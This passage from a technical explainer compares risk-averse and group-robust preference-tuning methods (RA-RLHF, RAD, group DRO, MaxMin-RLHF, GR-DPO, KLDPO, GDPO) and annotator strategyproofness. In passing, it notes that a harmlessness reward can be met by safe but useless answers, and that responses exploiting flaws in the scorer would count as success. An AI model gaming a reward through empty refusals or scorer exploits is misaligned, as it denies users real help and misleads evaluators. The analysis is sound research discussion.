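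On the harmlessness task there is hardly any trade-off to control. The policy trained at 0.1 beats the one trained at 0.9 at both tested levels and is within 0.06 of the risk-conditioned policy, a difference well inside the variation between seeds. A developer who cared only about this score could train once at a fixed level of 0.1. The trade-off that would justify an adjustable level is between harmlessness and helpfulness, but this task rewards only a low harm cost, so a policy that gave safe but useless answers could score very well.

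The results for larger models are hard to interpret because they differ from the Pythia-70M results by nearly constant amounts. Liu and colleagues also report scores for Pythia-2.8B on three benchmarks and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the harmlessness task. For each model and benchmark, they report 20 scores, from five RA-RLHF policies each trained at one risk level and tested at four. Every Pythia-2.8B score is higher than the matching Pythia-70M score by exactly 0.05 on harmlessness, 0.01 on sentiment and 0.005 on toxicity. Every Llama harmlessness score is higher by 0.11 or 0.12.

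Separately trained models wouldn't normally differ by a constant to the last reported digit, especially when harmlessness scores vary by about 0.2 between seeds. Until someone explains the pattern or reproduces the results with the released code, the larger models don't count as independent confirmation. The same caution applies to the comparisons in the table above and to the headline Llama figures, which are 8.68 for the risk-conditioned policy at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 8.63 for the matching RA-RLHF policy.

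The team also had Gemma 4, a Google language model that was not the training reward, rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10. On the harmlessness task, the untrained Pythia-70M won none of its comparisons with the risk-conditioned policy. The RA-RLHF policies trained for each tested level won between 52.5% and 56.4% of their comparisons with it, a slight advantage.

This is better evidence than the reward model's own scores, because it suggests that the training reduced harm that another model can recognise. It doesn't show that the tail objective was responsible, because the judge compared the risk-conditioned policy with untrained models and other risk-averse ones, but not with a policy trained on the average. A win rate also counts how often one response beats another, so it is a poor measure of how bad the worst responses are.

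Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not settle how to choose $\alpha$ for a given use. They also warn that someone could misuse the control to make a model less cautious, and recommend limiting high-stakes applications to a range of levels that developers have validated.

### RAD constrains the whole cost distribution

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), by Chittepu and colleagues, keeps Safe RLHF's separate helpfulness reward and harm cost. Instead of limiting the mean cost, it compares the entire distribution of costs with that of a reference policy, usually the model before preference tuning.

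The comparison uses first-order stochastic dominance. Let $Q_\theta(u)$ and $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)$ be the $u$-quantiles of cost under the trained and reference policies. The trained policy's costs are stochastically smaller if

$$Q_\theta(u) \le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1$$

To dominate the reference policy, a policy must have a cost no higher than the reference's at every percentile, including the median and the 99th. Every spectral risk measure of cost is then no higher either, so the developer needn't choose one in advance. But if the reference policy often leaks private data, a policy can dominate it and still leak data too often.

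Exact dominance is a difficult training target, so RAD adds up the quantile gaps in the policy's favour and requires the total to reach a level $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1 \big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u) - Q_\theta(u)\big)_+\, du \;\ge\; \kappa$$

A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint, as in Safe RLHF. A weighted version gives some quantiles more influence, using the same kind of weight function as a spectral risk measure.

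To estimate the gaps, the algorithm samples responses from both policies, scores them with the cost model and computes a set of quantiles for each policy. It then treats the comparison as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to turn one distribution into the other with the least total movement. In one dimension, the solution pairs values of equal rank. The algorithm adds a small entropy term that spreads each match over neighbouring values, which makes the result differentiable. Sinkhorn's algorithm, a standard iterative procedure, solves the smoothed problem and provides the signal for a policy gradient.

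Chittepu and colleagues compared RAD with Safe RLHF and with the model before preference tuning. They used held-out prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety comparisons, and tested generalisation beyond the training data on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They report that RAD's responses were less harmful than those of both alternatives and comparable in helpfulness to Safe RLHF's, and that RAD generalised better to HarmBench.

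The constraint doesn't guarantee a better tail, because it adds up gains at some quantiles and ignores losses at others. Suppose the reference policy has a cost of 0 on 99% of responses and 10 on the remaining 1%, while the trained policy has a cost of −1 on 98% and 10 on the remaining 2%. The trained policy's gains add up to 0.98, so it meets the constraint with $\kappa = 0.5$, even though it produces twice as many responses with a cost of 10. A policy that lowered the reference policy's worst costs to 0 and changed nothing else would gain only $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$ and fail.

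Putting all the weight on the tail doesn't fix this. With CVaR weights at $\alpha = 0.05$, each quantile in the highest 5% of costs gets a weight of 20. The first policy improves by 1 on three of those five percentage points. This gives $20 \times 0.03 \times 1 = 0.6$, so the policy still meets the constraint even though the average of its worst 5% of costs has risen from 2 to 3.4.

The paper notes that a large total does not by itself certify dominance. The missing quantity is the weighted sum of the losses. For weights $w(u)$ that integrate to 1 and never fall as cost rises,

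$$\int_0^1 w\,(Q_{\mathrm{ref}} - Q_\theta)_+\, du \;-\; \int_0^1 w\,(Q_\theta - Q_{\mathrm{ref}})_+\, du \;=\; \rho_w(C_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \rho_w(C_\theta)$$

where $\rho_w$ is the spectral risk of the costs $C$. In the example, the gains are 0.6 and the losses 2.0, so the difference is −1.4, which means that the CVaR of cost is 1.4 higher than under the reference policy. Requiring the difference to be positive would ensure that the chosen risk measure improves on the reference policy. Requiring the second integral to be zero would rule out losses at every quantile with a positive weight, which is the dominance that RAD set out to enforce.

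## Training for the worst-off group

A developer who knows which groups matter can train on whichever group currently has the worst average result, instead of on the lowest-scoring responses. Researchers first studied this objective in classifiers, where large networks often met it on the training data without becoming more accurate on the worst-off group in new data.

### Group DRO and overfitting

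Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise the worst-group mean loss. If $\ell_\theta$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$, and an adversary again divides a total weight of 1 among the groups, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_q\; \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_g[\ell_\theta]$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* on classifiers that tend to learn misleading shortcuts. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can score well by recognising the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, classifiers identify hair colour, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, they decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts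 it or does neither, and words such as "never" are misleading cues.

An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group was doing worst at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They instead multiply each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. This gradually shifts weight to groups whose losses stay high.

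With standard training, the networks eventually classified almost every training example correctly, in every group. The average loss and the worst-group loss were then both close to zero, which left group DRO with little to improve. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group:

| Dataset and training | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
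| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues describe the standard results as no improvement, which fits CelebA and MultiNLI better than Waterbirds. The large gains came when they kept the networks from fitting every training example, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping early. A network that can't fit every example has to get some wrong, and group DRO keeps those errors from concentrating in the rare group, as they do when training on the average. With early stopping, average accuracy was about 1 to 3 percentage points lower with group DRO than with average training.

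Small groups also overfit more than large ones. The team corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds with the strong weight penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The same problem can arise in preference tuning. The DPO loss on a comparison approaches zero as the policy favours the preferred response more strongly, so a network that memorises every comparison has a low loss in every group, even if it handles new prompts from the smallest group badly. Developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes through the data, which limits memorisation much as early stopping does. A worst-group objective partly undoes this protection because it makes the training steps larger on the same few examples from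 a small group.

### MaxMin-RLHF and the limits of one reward model

Groups of annotators can disagree about which answer is better, unlike the groups in these classification tasks, where a waterbird on land is still labeled a waterbird. Suppose that 80% of annotators belong to a majority that chooses answer A over answer B 90% of the time, and the rest belong to a minority that chooses A only 20% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 76\%$ of comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to this data gives A a reward 1.15 higher than B's, whereas one fitted only to the minority's choices would give A a reward 1.39 lower than B's.

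Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this into a theorem. Let $\eta_u$ be the share of annotators in group $u$. With two groups, the pooled preference rate differs from group $u$'s own rate by $1-\eta_u$ times the difference between the groups, which is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$ for the minority above. The theorem gives a lower bound on how much reward, after the KL penalty, group $u$ loses under the pooled policy compared with a policy trained for that group alone:

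$$\text{loss to group } u \;\ge\; c\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)\,/\,\beta^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, and $c$ combines several constants that depend on the model. The bound is larger for groups that are smaller and more distinctive. The paper's proof sketch squares the mismatch between rewards, which suggests that $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ should also be squared, but this wouldn't change which groups have the larger bound.

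The theorem, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result, measures loss against a policy tailored to one group. If groups want different answers, any single policy without information about who is asking, including the one MaxMin-RLHF trains, must fall short of the tailored policy for at least one group. The theorem supports the narrower claim that pooling puts more of the loss on small groups.

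MaxMin-RLHF first sorts annotators into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices, refits each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The method requires a record of which comparisons came from the same annotator, but no other information about annotators, such as age or country.

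The policy then maximises the lowest group reward $r_u$, minus the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At each iteration, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest mean reward and takes a PPO step using that group's reward model. Training on one group at a time brings back the abrupt switching between groups that Sagawa and colleagues had replaced. The method also requires rewards to be comparable across groups, which fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each group doesn't guarantee.

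In a small test, the team trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for simulated users, 80% of whom wanted positive reviews and 20% of whom wanted short ones. RLHF with one reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so a short, positive review suited everyone.

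A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators in three pairs of groups. The algorithm assigned every annotator to the correct group after four iterations. For one pair, the team also fitted single reward models to the combined data from both groups. When majority annotators outnumbered minority ones ten to one, the model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. When the two groups were equal in size, it predicted 66.8% and 70.4% of their choices, respectively.

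The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's answers to those of the untuned model when judging by each group's preferences. The figures are averages over the three pairs:

| Training | Group A (majority) | Group B (minority) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, ratio 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, ratio 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, ratio 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
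| One reward model, ratio 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin-RLHF helped the minority without apparent harm to the majority. However, it appears to have learned its group rewards from evenly divided annotators, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row, where group B's advantage is 4.3 points. Each evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives a single win rate a standard error of about 7 points. These results also don't show whether the clustering step would find a minority of one annotator in eleven.

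### GR-DPO step by step

GR-DPO applies the group DRO objective to DPO, so it needs no reward models. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) define the objective as the highest average DPO loss of any group. They call the general framework GRPO, which more often stands for group relative policy optimisation, where a "group" is a set of responses to one prompt.

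Let $N_g$ be the number of comparisons from group $g$ and $N$ the total. Each training step does the following:

1. Pick a group with probability $N_g/N$, and pick one of its comparisons.
2. Compute the DPO loss $\ell$ on that comparison and raise the group's weight: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(s\,\ell\,N/N_g)$, where $s$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the policy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - t\,(N/N_g)\,q_g \nabla \ell$, where $t$ is the learning rate.

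The paper's version also keeps $\theta$ within a bounded set, which its convergence proof requires. The loss is printed as $\log\sigma$ in the paper, but it should be $-\log\sigma$. Otherwise the algorithm would lower the weight of a group with a high loss.

Suppose a large group has 80% of the comparisons and a small one has 20%, each group has a weight of 0.5, and $s = 0.1$. The algorithm picks the small group, and the policy favours the wrong response by a margin of 1. The loss is $-\log\sigma(-1) = 1.31$ and $N/N_g$ is 5, so the group's weight is multiplied by $e^{0.1 \times 1.31 \times 5} = 1.93$, which raises it to 0.964. After rescaling, the small group has a weight of 0.66 and the large one 0.34. The policy then takes a step $5 \times 0.66 = 3.3$ times as large as an ordinary DPO step on the same comparison.

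If the algorithm had picked the large group and the policy had favoured the right response by a margin of 1, the loss would have been 0.31 and the large group's weight would have risen only to 0.51. The algorithm picks the large group four times as often, but its $N/N_g$ is four times smaller, so over many steps the group weights depend on the groups' average losses, not their sizes.

Small groups make the updates volatile. For a group with 1% of the data, $N/N_g$ is 100. The same loss and step size would multiply its weight by about 500,000, so a single comparison would give the group nearly all the weight.

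Ramesh and colleagues add a description of the group to each prompt, so the policy can give different groups different answers and the groups needn't compete. They prove that if the policy can represent any distribution, the robust objective has the same solution as the ordinary one, which is optimal for every combination of prompt and group. GR-DPO therefore matters when one network or a limited dataset can't fit every group well. It doesn't resolve disputes between users who want different answers, and the deployed system has to know which group a user belongs to.

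### GR-DPO's results

For their test on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named the country. The preferred response was the most popular answer in that country, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random.

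GR-IPO is a group-robust method that replaces the DPO loss with that of identity preference optimisation (IPO). DPO can keep widening the margin between two responses when the data always favours the same one. IPO limits this overfitting by using a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin.

Over five random seeds, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than IPO, and the gap between the best and worst countries narrowed. The paper describes these results in plots and words, and its text gives no average across countries, so it is unclear how much performance fell, if at all, in countries that were already doing well. The data is also limited, as China had only 309 examples, about 31 of them for testing.

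During training, GR-IPO raised the weights of groups 2 and 5, which had the lowest accuracy at the start. If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 examples. In that case, a method that gave extra weight to countries with little data would not have raised Japan's weight, because Japan has the most data of the five.

Ramesh and colleagues also ran synthetic tests with two groups whose true rewards were known. In some, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than IPO but chose worse actions for the worst-off group, judged by the true rewards. They attribute this to overfitting. But the loss had fallen on validation data too, so part of the problem may be that a lower preference loss doesn't always lead to better choices. GR-DPO did better in the same tests, with the lowest worst-group reward error of all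 the methods.

### When simpler reweighting does as well

A developer can instead give each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. When Ramesh and colleagues made the synthetic groups different in size but equally difficult, this weighting performed nearly as well as the robust methods, and in one set-up it matched GR-IPO exactly. When the groups were equal in size but not in difficulty, weighting by size had no effect because all the weights were equal. When groups are similar in both size and difficulty, the paper reports no significant advantage over ordinary training.

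Sagawa and colleagues made a similar comparison after tuning each method separately:

| Worst-group accuracy | Average loss | Weighting by size | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Fixed weights achieved most of the gain on the image datasets. On MultiNLI they did slightly worse than no weights, apparently because they emphasised the smallest group too much and the others too little. A developer with a few groups of known sizes should therefore try fixed weights first, and use adaptive weights if a group's loss stays high for reasons other than its size.

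Fixed weights can also fail because sometimes no choice of weights selects the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Suppose three candidate models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. The third has the lowest worst-group loss, but for any fixed weights, one of the first two has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, so minimising that average never selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights always exist when losses are convex, and give a counterexample for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks.

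*STaR-DRO* (2026) warns that spreading adaptive weights over every group can amplify noise when each group has few examples. Its method gives extra weight only to groups that remain difficult, and caps that extra weight. The paper proposes extending the method to preference tuning, where the noise would be worse because preference datasets usually have even fewer examples per group.

*TPO* (2026) objects that group DRO treats the data within each group as fixed. If the training data for one country consists mostly of questions about politics, worst-group training won't prepare the policy for users there who ask about medicine. TPO lets the adversary change the mix of groups, the mix of prompts within a group, and the preferences people express about those prompts.

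*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that the other GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, normalises rewards in a way that is structurally limited when different users' rewards follow different distributions. It proposes a modified version.

### Robustness without group labels

Many preference datasets don't record who made each comparison. A developer can still minimise the CVaR of the loss over comparisons, which means training on the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest losses. The earlier bound for unnamed groups shows that this protects any group that supplies at least a share $\alpha$ of the comparisons. But a high loss may come from a mistaken label instead of a neglected group, and the objective doesn't distinguish between these cases.

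CVaR is one case of a more general approach. *DARC* (2026), a paper on choosing responses when people disagree, describes this approach as minimising the worst expected loss over a set of distributions close to the training data. The measure of closeness determines which distributions are in the set.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed two versions for DPO. KLDPO limits the KL divergence between the adversary's distribution and the training data. In practice, it gives comparison $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, the weight

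$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

With a temperature $\tau$ of 1, three comparisons with losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 2.0 get weights of 11%, 19% and 70%. If developers treat the weights as constants when they compute the gradient, each step follows the gradient of the entropic risk measure with $\gamma = 1/\tau$.

The experiments used much lower temperatures, between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.005, a comparison whose loss is only 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. If the formula were applied literally, training would then depend mostly on the single hardest comparison in a batch. CVaR at the 5% level multiplies a weight by at most 20.

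The other version, Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), lets the adversary move examples as well as reweight them, but limits the average distance they move. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so Xu and colleagues approximate it by adding a penalty to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z \ell(z)\|^2}$$

Here $z$ is the example represented as numbers, and $\rho$ controls the penalty's strength. The penalty is large when a slight change to an example would change its loss a lot. A policy with a small penalty should therefore behave similarly on prompts close to the training prompts. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the chosen distance may not match what people consider similar. For example, changing one word of a medical question can reverse its meaning.

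Robustness may also require more data. For a simplified class of policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in WDPO's and KLDPO's parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. If these bounds are tight, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for WDPO and KLDPO, but 4 times as much for DPO. They leave open whether a better proof would close the gap.

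They tested both methods on preferences that changed between training and evaluation. In one test, they trained GPT-2 on a reward that gave a weight of 10% to anger and 90% to fear, then evaluated it on mixtures with more anger. DPO did best on mixtures close to the training one but got worse as they moved away from it, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. In another test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of qualities scored by a reward model, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five evaluation scores, three of which were not used in training.

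These results suggest that the methods can withstand changes in what people want. They don't show that any particular group is better off, because the tests changed the reward rather than the people. Both tests also used the same source of scores for training and evaluation, so a response that exploited errors in that source would have counted as a success.

Xu and colleagues also ran general benchmarks, which don't depend on the reward model. The table compares DPO with KLDPO at a temperature of 0.005:

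| Llama model | Method | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MUSR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion parameters | KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion parameters | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion parameters | KLDPO | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

KLDPO scored much higher than DPO on instruction following and mathematics, but the larger KLDPO model scored 10 points lower on multistep reasoning. The larger DPO model also scored lower in mathematics than the smaller one, which suggests that DPO may have damaged an ability the model already had. The comparison doesn't include the models before tuning, so KLDPO may have improved their mathematics or may have harmed it less than DPO did.

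### The egalitarian rule and its cost to everyone else

Chakraborty and colleagues base their objective on the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. One argument for the rule is that an average over preference data gives more weight to groups that supply more comparisons. If a company hires most of its annotators in one country, the average favours that country, even if most users live elsewhere. Worst-group objectives remove this dependence on each group's share of the data.

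Someone who could belong to any group and doesn't know the odds also has reason to choose the policy with the best worst case. But if they know that 95% of users are in one group, the average over users becomes a reasonable guide. The egalitarian rule is therefore easier to defend when developers don't know who will use the model, or when falling below some standard would be unacceptable for anyone.

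The main objection is that the rule ignores losses to everyone else. Suppose that 95% of users get a reward of 8 under one policy and the other 5% get 2. A second policy gives the two groups 3 and 2.1. The egalitarian rule favors the second policy, although it raises the smaller group's reward by only 0.1 and lowers everyone else's by 5. The average reward falls from 7.7 to 2.96.

The published results show much smaller declines, such as group DRO's drop of about 1 to 3 points in average accuracy. But in the image and text classification tasks, the correct answers suited every group, and in one of the tests of MaxMin-RLHF, one response suited everyone. The declines could be much larger when groups want opposite things.

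Ramesh and colleagues propose a compromise that mixes the average and worst-group losses:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g \;+\; \chi \max_g L_g$$

where $L_g$ is group $g$'s loss, $\mu_g$ its weight in the average and $\chi$ a setting between 0 and 1. With five equally weighted groups and $\chi = 0.5$, the worst group gets 60% of the weight and each of the others keeps 10%. If we apply the same mixture to the rewards in the example, weighting the groups by their share of users, the first policy wins unless $\chi$ exceeds about 0.98. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ open.

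Another compromise is to take the CVaR over groups, which limits each group's weight to its share of users divided by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a group with 1% of users could have at most 5% of the weight, too little to dominate training. With five equal groups, $\alpha = 0.4$ averages the two worst. This cap seems preferable when some groups are tiny, while the mixture is better at keeping some weight on every group.

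### Matching a distribution of preferences

When people want different answers to the same question, a model can also try to reflect the range of their views. Imagine that 95% of users want answer A and 5% want answer B, and that each user gets a reward of 1 for the answer they want and 0 for the other. Ignoring the KL penalty, the approaches lead to very different policies:

| Approach | Chance of answer A | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average reward |
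|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Match the population | 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.905 |
| Maximise the worst group's reward | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Put the group in the prompt | depends on the user | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst-group policy gives each answer half the time, however small the minority is. Matching the population's split helps the minority very little, because most of its members still get the answer they don't want. Matching makes more sense when the aim is to represent a population, as when a researcher uses a model to estimate how people would answer a survey.

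Ordinary preference tuning usually doesn't reproduce the population's split of preferences either. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is $\log 4$, and the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $4^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the policy reproduces the 4-to-1 split when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about a million to one, so the policy almost never gives the minority's preferred answer, even though the reward model fits the annotators' split correctly.

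*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect in DPO. As training went on, the policy increasingly favoured the majority's preferred responses, while the margins for the minority's preferred responses were negative and kept falling. This is partly unavoidable, because when the two groups disagree about a pair of responses, the policy can favour only one of them.

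Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) separates what a person believes from how a response expresses it. The model first produces a token for a belief, such as a degree of agreement with a statement, and then writes a response that fits it. One part of the loss compares the model's predicted distribution of beliefs with the population's. The other part is a DPO loss that compares responses given a particular belief, so people with opposing views no longer contribute conflicting labels to the same comparison.

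Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on simulated conversations about survey questions from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and on Amazon film reviews, where the rating served as the belief. They used GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. The distance between the model's beliefs and the population's grew during DPO training and steadily shrank during GDPO training.

Matching a population also means reproducing its mistakes. If 5% of people believe a false medical claim, a perfectly matched model would endorse it 5% of the time. GDPO lets designers set a different target distribution, but then they have to decide which views it should include. *A-IPO* (2025) raises the more practical objection that GDPO's performance depends heavily on dividing people correctly by belief or group.

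## How annotators, labels and group definitions distort a worst-group objective

If a group's annotators exaggerate, answer at random or record the wrong choice, worst-group training can focus on that group even though the policy already serves it well. The people whom the policy does fail may be missing from the developer's list of groups.

### Annotators who exaggerate

Suppose answers about medication can range from 0 (blunt) to 1 (very cautious), and two groups of annotators want 0.4 and 0.8. Each group's reward falls with the distance between the policy's answer and the group's preferred answer. The worst-group reward is highest at the midpoint, 0.6, which is 0.2 from what each group wants. If the second group's members choose between responses as though they wanted 1.0, the midpoint moves to 0.7, which is 0.1 from what they really want and 0.3 from what the first group wants.

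The first group can respond by claiming to want 0. If both groups exaggerate as far as the scale allows, the policy settles at 0.5, and neither group can do better by changing its own report. Any two true preferences on opposite sides of 0.5 lead to the same result, so the developer learns almost nothing from the annotation.

One annotator in a thousand can move an average only slightly by exaggerating. The midpoint depends on just the lowest and highest reports, so an annotator at either end moves it by half of any exaggeration, however many others take part. MaxMin-RLHF reduces this influence by fitting one reward model to each cluster of annotators, although a small coordinated team might get its own cluster.

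A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can ever get a better outcome by misreporting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, using an example with two labellers and two possible answers:

| Reward | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, true | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 1, reported | 0 | 0.75 |
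| Labeller 2, true and reported | 0.50 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the lower of the two labellers' rewards is 0.50 for A and 0.375 for B, so the policy chooses A. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike a feature of A that they don't care about, the lower reward for A falls to 0, the policy switches to B, and labeller 1's true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The proof covers only policies that always give the same answer. A randomised policy would choose B about 57% of the time, which would still raise labeller 1's true reward to 0.64.

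Their next result concerns Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises the average reward using cautious estimates. Suppose one labeller gains slightly from answer B, while everyone else weakly prefers A. B also has a feature that nobody cares about. If the lone labeller claims to value that feature as strongly as the model permits, the policy picks B and the average true reward falls almost to zero. This is an extreme case, because the others' preferences must be so weak that one labeller can outweigh them all, but it shows that objectives based on averages can be manipulated too.

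Maximising the minimum causes similar problems in other fields. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) shows that when people divide goods, every rule that always maximises the lowest utility is "obviously manipulable", even with three people and four items. Someone can see that lying could benefit them just by comparing its best or worst outcome with that of telling the truth.

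Developers should suspect exaggeration when a group's fitted reward is low but people from the same group rate the answers highly, knowing that their ratings won't affect training. In the medication example, when the policy gives 0.7, the answer is 0.3 from what the second group wants according to that group's reward model, but the true distance is 0.1.

### What a strategyproof rule gives up

Making honesty the best strategy for labellers can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, the average reward under any strategyproof method can be as low as $1/k$ of the best achievable. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem about elections, which implies that if three or more candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by lying, one fixed voter must always decide the result. Suppose this voter gets a reward of 1 from A and slightly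 less from B, while nine others get 1 from B and nothing from A. The rule picks A, for a total reward of 1 instead of nearly 10.

The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. Better rules exist when the options lie on a single scale and everyone prefers answers closer to their own ideal. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions* (Walsh, 2025) studies the equivalent problem of placing a facility among people who report their locations. One strategyproof rule picks 0.5 if the reports lie on both sides of it, and otherwise picks the report nearest to 0.5. In the medication example it picks 0.5, and the second group gains nothing by claiming 1.0. But that group is 0.3 from the answer, whereas it would be 0.2 away if everyone reported honestly and the rule picked the midpoint. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee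 that the largest distance is less than twice the smallest possible.

Outside information, such as an earlier survey, can help. Walsh also analyses a rule that picks the predicted best answer whenever it lies between the lowest and highest reports. If the survey suggested 0.6, the rule would pick 0.6 whether the second group reported 0.8 or 1.0. Utility here is 1 minus the distance from the chosen answer, so a bad prediction can leave someone with none. Walsh limits this damage by moving extreme predictions toward the middle. If predictions must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, the best achievable minimum utility is at most 2.5 times the rule's minimum utility, however wrong the prediction.

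A lottery is another way to discourage exaggeration. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, analyse a rule that picks the lowest or highest report with equal probability. In the medication example, each group's expected distance is 0.2, the same as at the midpoint. If the second group reports 1.0, its expected distance rises to 0.3, so exaggerating leaves it worse off. This suits worst-group training, which already averages each group's reward over many responses. However, every answer is 0.4 away from what one of the groups wants.

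The benefit also disappears when answers differ in many ways. Barak and Talgam-Cohen show that as the number of dimensions grows, the best guarantee any strategyproof lottery can offer falls to that of always following one fixed person. Responses can vary in tone, length, caution and content, so rules designed for a single dimension may offer little protection.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It fits a set of reward weights to each labeller, with a margin of error, and takes the median of each weight across labellers. It then scores every policy using the least favourable medians that the margins allow, and picks the policy with the best score. With $d$ reward features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided that each labeller's data covers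 the possible policies well. The loss of average reward is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The second term is small only when $n$ is much larger than $k^2 d$. With 100 labellers and 10 features, each person would have to make far more than 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. The guarantees also assume that rewards are linear and that the policy can adjust every feature independently.

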